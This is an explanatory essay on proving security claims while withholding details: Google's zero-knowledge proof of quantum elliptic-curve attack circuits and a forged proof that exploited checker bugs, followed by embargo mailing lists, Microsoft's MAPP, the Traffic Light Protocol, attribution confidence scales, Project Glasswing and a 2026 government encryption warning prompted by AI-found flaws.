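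### How Google made the proof

Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as input. The program first computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash and publishes it along with the claimed limits on size. It then generates 9,024 pairs of points, simulates the circuit on each pair while counting the gates, and compares each result with the correct sum. It accepts the circuit only if every result is correct and the gate counts stay within the limits.

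An ordinary computer can simulate Google's circuits, though it cannot simulate most large quantum circuits. Google's circuits add two points, which is a conventional calculation, and the quantum computer's advantage comes from doing it on a vast number of inputs at once. The circuits use reversible versions of conventional logic gates, along with certain measurements and corrections that are also easy to simulate. Babbush and colleagues call circuits of this kind "kickmix" circuits.

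Running the program on Google's computers would convince only Google, so the team ran it inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine made by Succinct Labs. SP1 simulates a simple processor and records its state at every clock cycle, billions of times in this case. Each state must follow from the previous one according to fixed rules, which SP1 can express as equations. It splits the record into pieces of about four million instructions, proves that each piece follows the rules, and combines these proofs into one.

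At that stage, the proof was not guaranteed to hide the circuit, so the team wrapped it in a second type of proof, Groth16, which is very short and is guaranteed to hide the circuit. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge the proof, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge.

Publishing the proof revealed a little about Google's methods, namely that the circuits use reversible conventional logic and process the key in chunks. Other recent work on the problem does the same.

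### How much 9,024 tests prove

A circuit that gives a wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs passes all 9,024 random tests with probability (1 − ε)^9024. For ε = 1%, this is about 2^−130, which is effectively zero. Much smaller error rates can get through:

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests | Average number of attempts to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 × 10^−40 | 2 × 10^39 |
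| 0.3% | 1.7 × 10^−12 | 600 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.00012 | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.41 | 2.5 |

The number of attempts matters because nobody outside Google chose the tests, whereas in the old mathematical contests the rival set the problems. The program feeds the secret circuit into a hash function, SHAKE256, and uses the output to pick the test points, which is a version of the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. This prevents the authors from picking easy tests first and then building a circuit to pass them, because any change to the circuit produces a completely different set of tests.

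But someone with a slightly faulty circuit can keep changing it until the hash gives a set of tests that it passes. Flipping a bit and immediately flipping it back changes the hash but not what the circuit computes. They can add such pairs of flips in different places, run the tests on an ordinary computer each time, and produce the computationally demanding proof only once, for the version that passes.

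People have done this in practice. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to improve point-addition circuits, which were checked with the same type of test. Contestants could vary 48 bits without affecting a circuit's function, which allowed about 280 trillion attempts. They called this search "nonce hunting", and it was a recognised technique because the rules accepted circuits with occasional errors. One circuit that the organisers adapted from a leading entry was right on 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs. At that error rate, passing 9,024 tests would take about 31 million attempts, which is feasible.

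Google ran 9,024 tests because a prover could keep retrying until a faulty circuit passed. If a sceptic had chosen the test points, a circuit with a 1% error rate would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of passing 1,375 tests. With 9,024 tests, a prover who could make 2^80 attempts would still have almost no chance of getting that circuit to pass.

Outsiders can therefore safely conclude that Google's circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs. If the team ran the tests only once, the true figure is probably much higher, because passing them all would put the error rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But outsiders cannot tell how many times the team tried.

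An attack seems to be possible even if only 99% of the values are correct. Babbush and colleagues point out that Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong values, and that an error rate of 1% would make it fail at most 1% of the time. Symbolic Software objected that the paper does not work out how errors build up over 28 additions. As a rough guide, if each addition made another 1% of the values wrong, about three-quarters would still be right after all 28. The attacker might sometimes have to run the algorithm again, which could matter for a theft that has to finish within ten minutes but hardly at all for a theft from an old wallet.

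### The forged proof

On 17 April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits published a proof that Google's original software accepted as valid. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. The proof correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a secret file, but the program should have rejected that file. Ryan had not improved the quantum algorithm or broken the proof system's cryptography.

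Each safety check adds to the computation a proof requires, and Google had left some out, presumably for that reason. In the circuit file, a number identifies the type of each operation, and there are 18 valid types. The simulator used this number to select first which counter to increase and then what to do to the qubits, without checking that the number was valid. Certain invalid numbers made the program run past the end of its first list of instructions and into the second, where it carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it.

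The simulator also failed to check that each operation stored its result in a different qubit from its inputs. If all three qubits of a Toffoli gate are the same one, the result is always zero, whatever the qubit held before. A real quantum computer cannot erase information this way, and much of the difficulty in designing a quantum circuit is clearing temporary results without erasing information. Ryan could ignore that restriction and build the circuit from ordinary logic.

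An early version needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller circuit. Ryan then matched Google's count by finding a more compact way to do the division step. The final circuit actually used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's.

The reported total of zero was obviously absurd, but Ryan could have chosen any figure. A forged proof claiming two million gates would have looked like ordinary progress, and nobody could have detected the forgery from the proof alone.

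Google corrected the program and published new proofs. Every proof comes with a verification key that identifies the exact program behind it. The first eight characters of Google's key changed from 00ca4af6 to 005e287a. A forgery made with the old program fails verification under the new key, so readers need to know which key to use.

Trail of Bits considered Google's scientific claims unaffected, and nobody seriously suspected the team of exploiting the bugs in its own checker. But for 17 days the proof showed only that Google had either a good circuit or a way to trick the checker. Most readers who believed the announcement were relying on the team's reputation.

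The hashes of the circuits changed as well. Babbush and colleagues say that they switched to hashing the circuit files directly and that the circuits are the same. Until Google publishes the circuits, outsiders have to take this on trust. Another zero-knowledge proof could have shown that a single circuit matched both hashes.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute trust" instead of removing it. Readers no longer have to trust experts who have seen the circuit, but they must trust the checking program, the compiler and the proof system. Ryan could find the bugs in the checking program only because Google had published it with good instructions. The bugs would have lasted longer if the program had been secret, and the corrected version has at least survived a determined attack.

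### The open circuits of June

The forgery did not reveal Google's circuits. Bischoff wrote that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but according to Gidney nobody matched it until the start of June, two months after the announcement. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, then described two circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's, and published the code.

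| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

The hardest part of adding points is division, which these circuits do with a version of Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors. Schrottenloher split the algorithm into two parts. The first works through the steps and records the choice made at each one, and the second replays those choices to compute the answer. This saves qubits because the two parts do not need all their working numbers at the same time.

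The idea of recording and replaying came from earlier work by Tanuj Khattar, a co-author of Google's paper, and colleagues. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that others could foreseeably work out the secret. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a more efficient way to multiply while working on a different quantum algorithm, and multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources when adding points. Gidney knew that anyone who read those papers could combine the ideas, and had not expected the secret to last the year.

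Schrottenloher's circuits are also the best public evidence that Google was telling the truth. They provide the independent reproduction of the estimates that Symbolic Software had asked for. Schrottenloher tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs without a failure, though for speed the simulation replaced some exact arithmetic with ordinary functions instead of running every gate. Anyone can rerun the tests or study the design, so even someone who distrusts every part of Google's proof has good reason to believe Google's figures.

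Progress then sped up. Eigen Labs launched ECDSA.Fail in late May, and more than 100 people and their AI agents took part over about eight weeks. By 26 July, their best circuit needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. Its score, the product of those two numbers, is half that of Google's low-gate circuit. Long and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because the contest set a slightly easier task, with one of the two points known in advance. Their adapted version, which removes this advantage, still needs fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits.

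### Whether to publish

Google's team had published this kind of circuit before. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress has made doing so too risky, because a detailed design could help whoever first builds a suitable machine. They also think estimates of the resources an attack needs must be public, since people who believe an attack is further away than it is may delay preparing for it. An estimate without evidence can also do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on confidence. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to address all of these concerns.

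They justify the secrecy by analogy with coordinated disclosure, which allows longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google had consulted the US government and urge other research teams to do as Google did.

The analogy with ordinary software flaws is weaker than it looks, because the fix here is to replace the cryptography in much of the world's software. The US government plans to finish by 2035, and Google aims to finish in its own systems by 2029. Withholding details for two months would often protect users from an ordinary flaw, but it makes almost no difference when the fix takes years. Trail of Bits also points out that zero-knowledge proofs cannot replace the eventual release of details, which defenders use and other researchers need to build on the work.

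When Aaronson heard of the result, he first thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need. They did not publish the figure, though other scientists had openly published their results on nuclear fission only a year before. Aaronson wondered whether quantum computing was approaching a similar point. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected strongly disagreed. They said their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. Publishing might frighten people who were still using vulnerable systems, they said, but perhaps that was necessary.

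The comparison does not quite support what Google did. Frisch and Peierls kept quiet about the number because it was dangerous to reveal how little uranium a bomb needed. Google published its number and withheld the method. If the comparison holds, Google should have said nothing, which would also have left defenders without a warning.

Gidney was happy to try a zero-knowledge proof but now thinks researchers should "just publish openly". One of Gidney's three reasons is that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney estimates that wide publicity could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. ECDSA.Fail was a direct result of Google's paper.

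Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find, because researchers no longer have to worry that they are wasting their time. Gidney cites the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Aaronson had already predicted in April that the secret probably would not last once other groups knew there was something to find.

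Any believable announcement would have both effects, but a proof makes them stronger because rivals have less reason to doubt that the solution is real. A proof that is more convincing to defenders also gives everyone else more encouragement to look for the solution. Open publication attracts attention too, but researchers who publish openly are no longer counting on secrecy.

Gidney's remaining reason is the researchers' safety. A proof identifies someone who knows the secret, and a criminal or a hostile government could try to force it out of them. This danger is remote while no quantum computer can run the attack, but it would be much more immediate for someone who proved they had a working exploit for a popular phone.

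These reasons apply unevenly to ordinary software flaws. Announcing a flaw with a proof would probably make someone else more likely to find it during an embargo. But a proof could be useful when a vendor denies a flaw, because the public could check the claim without receiving the exploit. The researcher would first have to write a test that everyone accepts as fair, which is impossible while the vendor and the researcher disagree about what the software is supposed to prevent.

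Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) described Google's announcement as part of a turn towards concealing details that competitors or criminals might use. The same day, a group at the California Institute of Technology announced a design for a code-breaking quantum computer and a company to build it. Outside researchers found some crucial error-correction steps too vague to evaluate, and the group offered no cryptographic proof to compensate for the missing detail. Symbolic Software worried that less scrupulous teams might instead learn to offer a proof and refuse all further questions. So far, though, other teams have not generally followed Google's example. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, their joint statement withheld the methods and included no proof.

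## Sharing evidence within a limited circle

A zero-knowledge proof can persuade defenders that an attack exists, but it doesn't show them what to patch or block. They need some of the evidence for that, so authors often send it to a limited group of defenders who agree to keep it secret, while the public learns little or nothing.

### Mailing lists for operating-system distributors

The security project Openwall hosts linux-distros, the private list on which Linux distributors coordinate their fixes, and a broader list called distros.

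Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out who can join. A distributor must have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A distributor that only rebuilds another's product needs a convincing reason to join. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public oss-security list, must vouch for the applicant, and members discuss each application in public.

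Members receive the finder's report, sometimes with an exploit. They can use it for almost nothing except preparing a fix for their own users, and they may not even hint at the flaw outside the team working on it. They also may not release the fix quietly during the embargo, which can last up to 14 days, though Openwall prefers fewer than seven. A member who leaks something must tell the reporter and the list immediately, then investigate how it happened. When the embargo ends, the finder must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix the flaw too, but can hold back a separate exploit for up to 30 days.

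Openwall also publishes when each report reached the private lists and when it became public. Members received 139 embargoed reports between January and October 2026, and the median embargo lasted 6.7 days. In nine of those ten months, at least one embargo exceeded the 14-day limit, though in four of those nine the longest overran by less than a day. The longest embargo, at almost 58 days, covered a report that the eventual public message called "AI slop". These records let outsiders confirm afterwards that the sharing took place and how long it lasted, and few private circles keep them.

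The Linux kernel's security team does not warn distributors. In the online discussion *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, a reader quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman's explanation that the team would otherwise have to tell everyone about everything. To warn them, the finder therefore has to contact the list once the kernel's developers have a fix. The lists may see fewer kernel flaws in future because the developers now publicly handle fixes for bugs found with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026).

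### Microsoft's advance notices

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the monthly update, so that the firms' software can block attacks on computers that still lack the patch. Before they had this notice, firms released such protection hours or days after an update. By the time Microsoft published *IRL* (2012), they usually had it ready when the update came out.

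To join, a firm must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. It has to build its own protections from the information it receives, and it cannot sell attack tools, even for testing. It must also declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to someone else. Microsoft then places it in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Who belongs to it |
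|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms with a legal duty to report flaws, who get general information and no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced firms that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not stated | Highly trusted firms, by invitation, that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft can give its partners technical details of flaws, the addresses of malicious websites, fingerprints of malicious files and occasionally a proof of concept. Thirty days after Microsoft releases the update, partners have to report which flaws they built protection against. These reports allow Microsoft, but not the public, to judge whether a firm uses the information well.

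### Indicators of compromise and attackers' methods

Firms that want to warn others about an attack need to share different kinds of evidence. An indicator of compromise is a trace others can use to detect the same attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server the attackers control. Security researchers call descriptions of how attackers work "tactics, techniques and procedures". For example, a firm might report that a group emails false invoices to steal passwords, then copies files at night through the victim's own backup software.

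*Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) ranks the traces of an attack, called indicators, by how hard they are for the attacker to change. Recompiling a program is enough to change its fingerprint. Moving to a new server takes more effort, and working out a new way to carry out the attack takes the most. Attackers who learn that defenders are watching an address can abandon it, which is one reason to share the more easily changed indicators privately, as Anthropic did in 2025.

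An indicator also lets some recipients check the claim themselves. Suppose a sender tells a hospital that attackers are using the address 203.0.113.7. If the hospital's logs show a payroll computer contacting that address every night for no known reason, the hospital has its own evidence in addition to the sender's word.

A match with a shared indicator does not prove that a hospital has been attacked, because attackers often hijack servers that also have legitimate uses. If the hospital finds no match, it has learned little about whether others are under attack. A match also does not identify the attacker, since unrelated groups can use the same freely available malware. Indicators can therefore be good evidence that someone is carrying out an attack, at least for the recipients who find them, but they are much weaker evidence of who the attacker is.

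### The Traffic Light Protocol

Most senders use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* to tell recipients quickly how far they may pass a message on. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The messages below are invented examples from a bank that has found intruders in its network.

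| Label | Who may see the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | "They are still in our payment system. We will cut them off at six tonight." |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | "They got in through our file server, which runs version 4.2. Check yours." |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | "Their malware contacts 203.0.113.7. Block it for yourselves and your clients." |
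| TLP:GREEN | The security community, but not through public channels | "Someone is sending bank staff false courier invoices." |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | "Attackers are using a flaw that version 4.3 fixes. Install it now." |

"Clients" here means those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A recipient who wants to share a message more widely has to ask the sender.

The labels are not legally binding (CISA, *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide*, 2022), so they depend on recipients remembering the definitions and acting in good faith. Even specialists get the definitions wrong. Paine's guide, which the IETF published, swaps the meanings of AMBER and AMBER+STRICT, so a reader who followed it could send clients something the sender meant to keep within one organisation.

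Many of these messages pass through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership groups that usually serve a single sector, such as banking, health care or electricity. If a bank sends its centre an AMBER message, the centre's managers may forward it to every member, but recipients must not pass it to other members. If the message is marked AMBER+STRICT, the managers need the bank's permission before forwarding it.

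CISA lets recipients use AMBER+STRICT information to protect another organisation, as long as they do not share the information. Openwall forbids even this on its lists, because the protection would be a change to software that anyone can inspect.

### Confidence without sources

Governments and companies also publish conclusions about attacks while keeping their sources secret. Readers then have only the conclusion and the author's stated confidence in it, so it helps if the wording has a fixed meaning.

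US intelligence assessments distinguish how likely something is from how much confidence analysts have in that judgement. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' standard for analytic writing, defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. Analysts use a separate scale of low, moderate and high confidence to rate the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. For example, an analyst could judge that a particular group is very likely behind an attack but have low confidence in that judgement, while having high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive tells analysts not to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

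Another system, used by NATO countries and often called the Admiralty code, rates the source and the information separately. A letter from A to E shows how reliable the source has been, and F means its reliability can't be judged. A number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) shows how credible the information is, and 6 means its credibility can't be judged. An implausible rumour from a usually reliable informant would be B5, and a stranger's story that other sources confirm would be F1. A published report could attach these ratings to its findings without naming anyone.

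Readers still have to trust the author to apply the scales honestly. The scales would be more useful if readers could later check how often an author's "almost certain" judgements proved right, but who carried out an attack often never becomes public.

Outside government, there is also no common standard for attributing cyberattacks. The RAND study *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) reviewed prominent attacks and found that investigators used no standard method and no shared scale of confidence. "High confidence" from two security firms might therefore mean different things. Davis and colleagues thought an attribution was more believable if it had strong evidence, a transparent method that included independent review, and skilled, unbiased investigators who were usually right.

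A study paid for by Microsoft proposed an international body that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence along with its findings. The body would include experts from rival countries but have no government members. The lead author told CyberScoop (*International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*) that including governments would be too difficult politically. Microsoft had earlier called for a body made up of governments.

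Davis and colleagues acknowledge that excluding governments has a serious drawback. Some attacks can be traced only with intelligence that governments hold, so the proposed body might reach no conclusion about them. Its usefulness would depend on how much evidence private investigators can already find, and would be lowest when a government asks the public to believe a claim without showing the evidence.

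Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, offer governments a framework for deciding when to name an attacker. They describe the decision as complex, with many trade-offs, and say it requires a clear understanding of the operation. The framework may improve these decisions, but readers who see only the resulting statement cannot tell how carefully officials made them. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* asks governments for "reasonable transparency", which means explaining their reasoning even when they withhold some of the evidence. This would at least let readers look for gaps in the argument.

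### Leaks and suspected leaks

When a secret gets out of a circle, it can be hard to tell whether anyone leaked it. In May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Kim planned to publish on 12 May, but published everything, including an exploit, about four hours after the report reached the linux-distros mailing list on the afternoon of 7 May. According to LWN's *Dirty Frag*, Kim wrote that the embargo had been broken and that the list's maintainers had asked for publication.

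This looked like a leak from the list, but that evening *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) offered another explanation. SiCk described building an exploit from a fix already in a public kernel repository, after another expert had publicly pointed out the fix's significance. SiCk had not known about the embargo or had any contact with the people keeping it. That account covers only SiCk's own exploit, so it cannot rule out a leak elsewhere, but it shows that the secret could have come out without one.

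Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once a fix is in a public repository. It sometimes makes an exception for kernel flaws if the fix does not look like a security fix. An embargo under this exception depends on nobody outside the circle recognising that the change fixes a security flaw.

Microsoft faced a similar question on a larger scale in July 2025, when attackers used flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese government, which denied involvement. According to the news site teiss, Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts concluded that a member had probably misused the information.

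The dates fit the programme's timetable. The monthly update was due on 8 July, the last two notices came five days and one day before it, and the notice of 24 June presumably went to the invited group. A leak from any of these tiers could explain the timing, but so could attackers finding the flaws themselves. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but its spokesperson would not discuss the findings and mentioned only "multiple working theories on the cause" (Claims Journal, 2025).

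Microsoft nevertheless changed its rules that month for partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These include China, where a 2021 law sets a 48-hour limit. Those partners had been receiving information at least 24 hours before an update. Microsoft stopped sending them proof-of-concept code and said they would get a more general written description when the patches came out. Under its current rules, they get general information six hours before the patches.

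A firm that gets six hours' notice of a patch can wait until the patch is public and still meet a 48-hour reporting duty, though nothing prevents it from reporting sooner. The change did not expel Chinese firms, and Microsoft still listed Alibaba and Baidu as partners in June 2026. But these firms' customers may now have to wait longer for protection, whether or not any of the firms leaked anything.

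Before the 2025 suspicions, Microsoft had accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaching its non-disclosure agreement in 2012, and had suspected at least two others of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers in 2021.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Sharing evidence within a limited circle can be unfair to those outside it, even if nothing leaks. A security firm outside MAPP, Microsoft's programme for giving security vendors early details of vulnerabilities, starts work on the day of the update, when attackers can start studying the patch too. The same concern arose over Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 large organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in their systems.

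Quartz reported that Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme. In *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that the agreements partners signed included confidentiality protections. Partners had asked for these because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. The two accounts are compatible, since a confidentiality clause in a broader contract can restrict people as much as a separate agreement. Neither account quotes the clause, so it is unclear what partners could not say.

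In the week before 18 May 2026, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their involvement and share findings, tools, code and advice with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners still had to follow responsible-disclosure norms, so they could not simply publish instructions for attacking unpatched software.

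Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. His letter appears to date from 18 May, after Anthropic had started to inform partners, so it probably did not cause the change. However, lawmakers and others had been pressing for one.

The new terms allow partners to share information but do not require it. A small hospital still depends on a partner choosing to warn it, and may never learn that the partner had any to share.

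### What "shared with partners" can support

When a company announces that it has shared its evidence with partners, outsiders usually cannot tell how much it shared or with how many partners. It may have sent 50 firms a complete technical report or one firm a single paragraph. Unless the company names a recipient, outsiders don't know whom else to ask about what was shared.

Naming someone who has received the withheld evidence makes the claim riskier to invent, because the recipient can deny it. If the recipient confirms only that it received something, readers know that some evidence exists but not whether it is any good. They learn much more if the recipient explains how it checked the claim, for example by reproducing the flaw on its own computers or finding the indicators of compromise in its own logs. The check has to be independent, since five partners who repeat the same briefing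 are still relying on one source.

Like Mozilla, the security company Palo Alto Networks publicly credited Mythos with finding more flaws than the company's usual methods could have, according to Quartz. Such statements are good evidence about a company's own products but little evidence about the flaws that Anthropic reported in other people's software.

A recipient's silence is harder to interpret. Under Glasswing's original terms, a partner that had found nothing useful and one that had found 100 critical flaws might both have said nothing. Now that partners may speak, continued silence counts only slightly against the claim, because a partner with 100 unpatched flaws still has a good reason to keep quiet.

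## Government warnings that rest on secret evidence

Governments regularly ask people to act on evidence that only officials have seen. The most routine example is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used.

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA defines reliable evidence as evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, including attacks on decoy machines, but scanning the internet for vulnerable systems and publishing a proof of concept do not.

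Each entry in CISA's catalogue gives the product, the required action, a deadline, and whether CISA knows of ransomware gangs using the flaw. It rarely includes the evidence of exploitation, which may come from other agencies, vendors or researchers. Under the November 2021 directive that created the catalogue, civilian federal agencies had two weeks by default to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. If they could not fix a product, they had to take it off their networks.

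Agencies have to trust CISA on only one point, that someone is using the flaw. The flaw is public, so anyone can study it. Companies such as VulnCheck also keep their own lists of exploited flaws, which may support or cast doubt on an entry in CISA's. If CISA is wrong, an agency has only installed a patch sooner than it needed to. The US government's December 2026 warning about encryption required much more trust, because it named no product, flaw or finder.

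### The encryption warning of December 2026

That summer, Anthropic had suggested that researchers consider how to react if a model found cryptographic flaws "where attacks do have an immediate real-world impact", according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

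Anthropic handled its finding about HAWK much like a software flaw, telling the scheme's designers in June and publishing in July. The designers withdrew the scheme a day later. No single maintainer could withdraw a method that protects most of the internet.

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, issued a joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. It described the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

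The two statements are compatible, and the NSA signed both, although ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented them as a disagreement between the agencies. An attack that takes months of computing for each target could be a serious danger to a few organisations without being widespread. An attack that is too expensive today could also matter now, because spies can record encrypted messages and read them later. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose.

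According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the theoretical papers Anthropic had published two days earlier, but would not name the companies involved. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters on 3 December that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, according to CNA. He gave no details, so outsiders do not know whether the NCSC had tested the discovery itself or was relying on the Americans.

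Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also backed the government's advice. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), they supported moving to the new standards as soon as possible. They did not vouch for the discoveries in that statement, and a company could have signed it without seeing them. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also confirmed that his company had been briefed, saying, "Yes, it's a big deal."

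Later that week, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the finders. They said that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not say whether they had found the same weakness, so their findings may not confirm each other. Their most persuasive evidence is that both are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is expensive, which supports their claims, but the support is weaker because both companies also want to be seen taking the threat seriously.

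### Working out what the warning meant

Within two days, outsiders had several answers to the question of which systems were affected.

| Source | Systems thought to be affected |
|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | "Some cryptography currently in use" |
| NCSC | Algorithms in use, but not the post-quantum standards |
| Matthew Prince of Cloudflare | Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves |
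| An unnamed source who spoke to NBC News | Two elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but not RSA |
| Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer | Probably elliptic curves of 256 bits |

Computers mainly use RSA and elliptic curves to agree on secret keys and prove their identity online. Google's withheld circuits were also designed to attack a 256-bit curve, but they need a quantum computer that nobody has built. The NSA described the discoveries as an addition to the quantum threat, which suggests the attacks run on ordinary computers, though neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed this.

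Valsorda based this conclusion on the NSA's detailed advice, according to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. The NSA told operators to use the strongest older methods on its approved list where post-quantum methods are not yet available. That list includes RSA with 3,072-bit keys and a 384-bit curve, but no 256-bit curves. Advice about which methods to avoid can reveal which ones are weak, much as a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes.

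The clue is weaker than it looks, because the NSA would have given much the same advice whatever the companies had found. Its approved list dates from 2015, when it dropped P-256 (Wang 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). Better evidence came on 3 December, when Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256. Both make web browsers and would have little reason to single out that curve if the problem lay elsewhere.

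Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness for over a decade and warned the public only because AI models could now find it too. Wang doubts that the agency could otherwise be confident that a new attack would not soon extend to larger curves. But the NSA recommended those curves only as a stopgap, and the largest available curve might be the best stopgap even if nobody was sure of it. Wang's theory is a guess, but it is hard to refute while OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the dates of their discoveries. It is also hard to refute because the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it might gain from leaving a flaw unfixed, as a software vendor would not with its own product.

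### The lattice papers and their reviewers

By contrast, Anthropic published its four papers of 30 November in full and stated that they had no practical consequences for today's systems. The papers concern lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that form the basis of two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. One paper describes a quantum attack that beats earlier methods, but only on keys far larger than anyone uses.

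Anthropic had privately shared the findings with cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Those reviewers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose assessment came out the same day as the papers. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, who had worked on zero-knowledge proofs of software flaws. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break, whom to tell and how to prepare for the next one.

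The members had two weeks to read the proofs and work out how much computing the attack would need. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, told ITPro in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The group could therefore be very confident that the attack was impractical in its current form, although it expected others to improve it.

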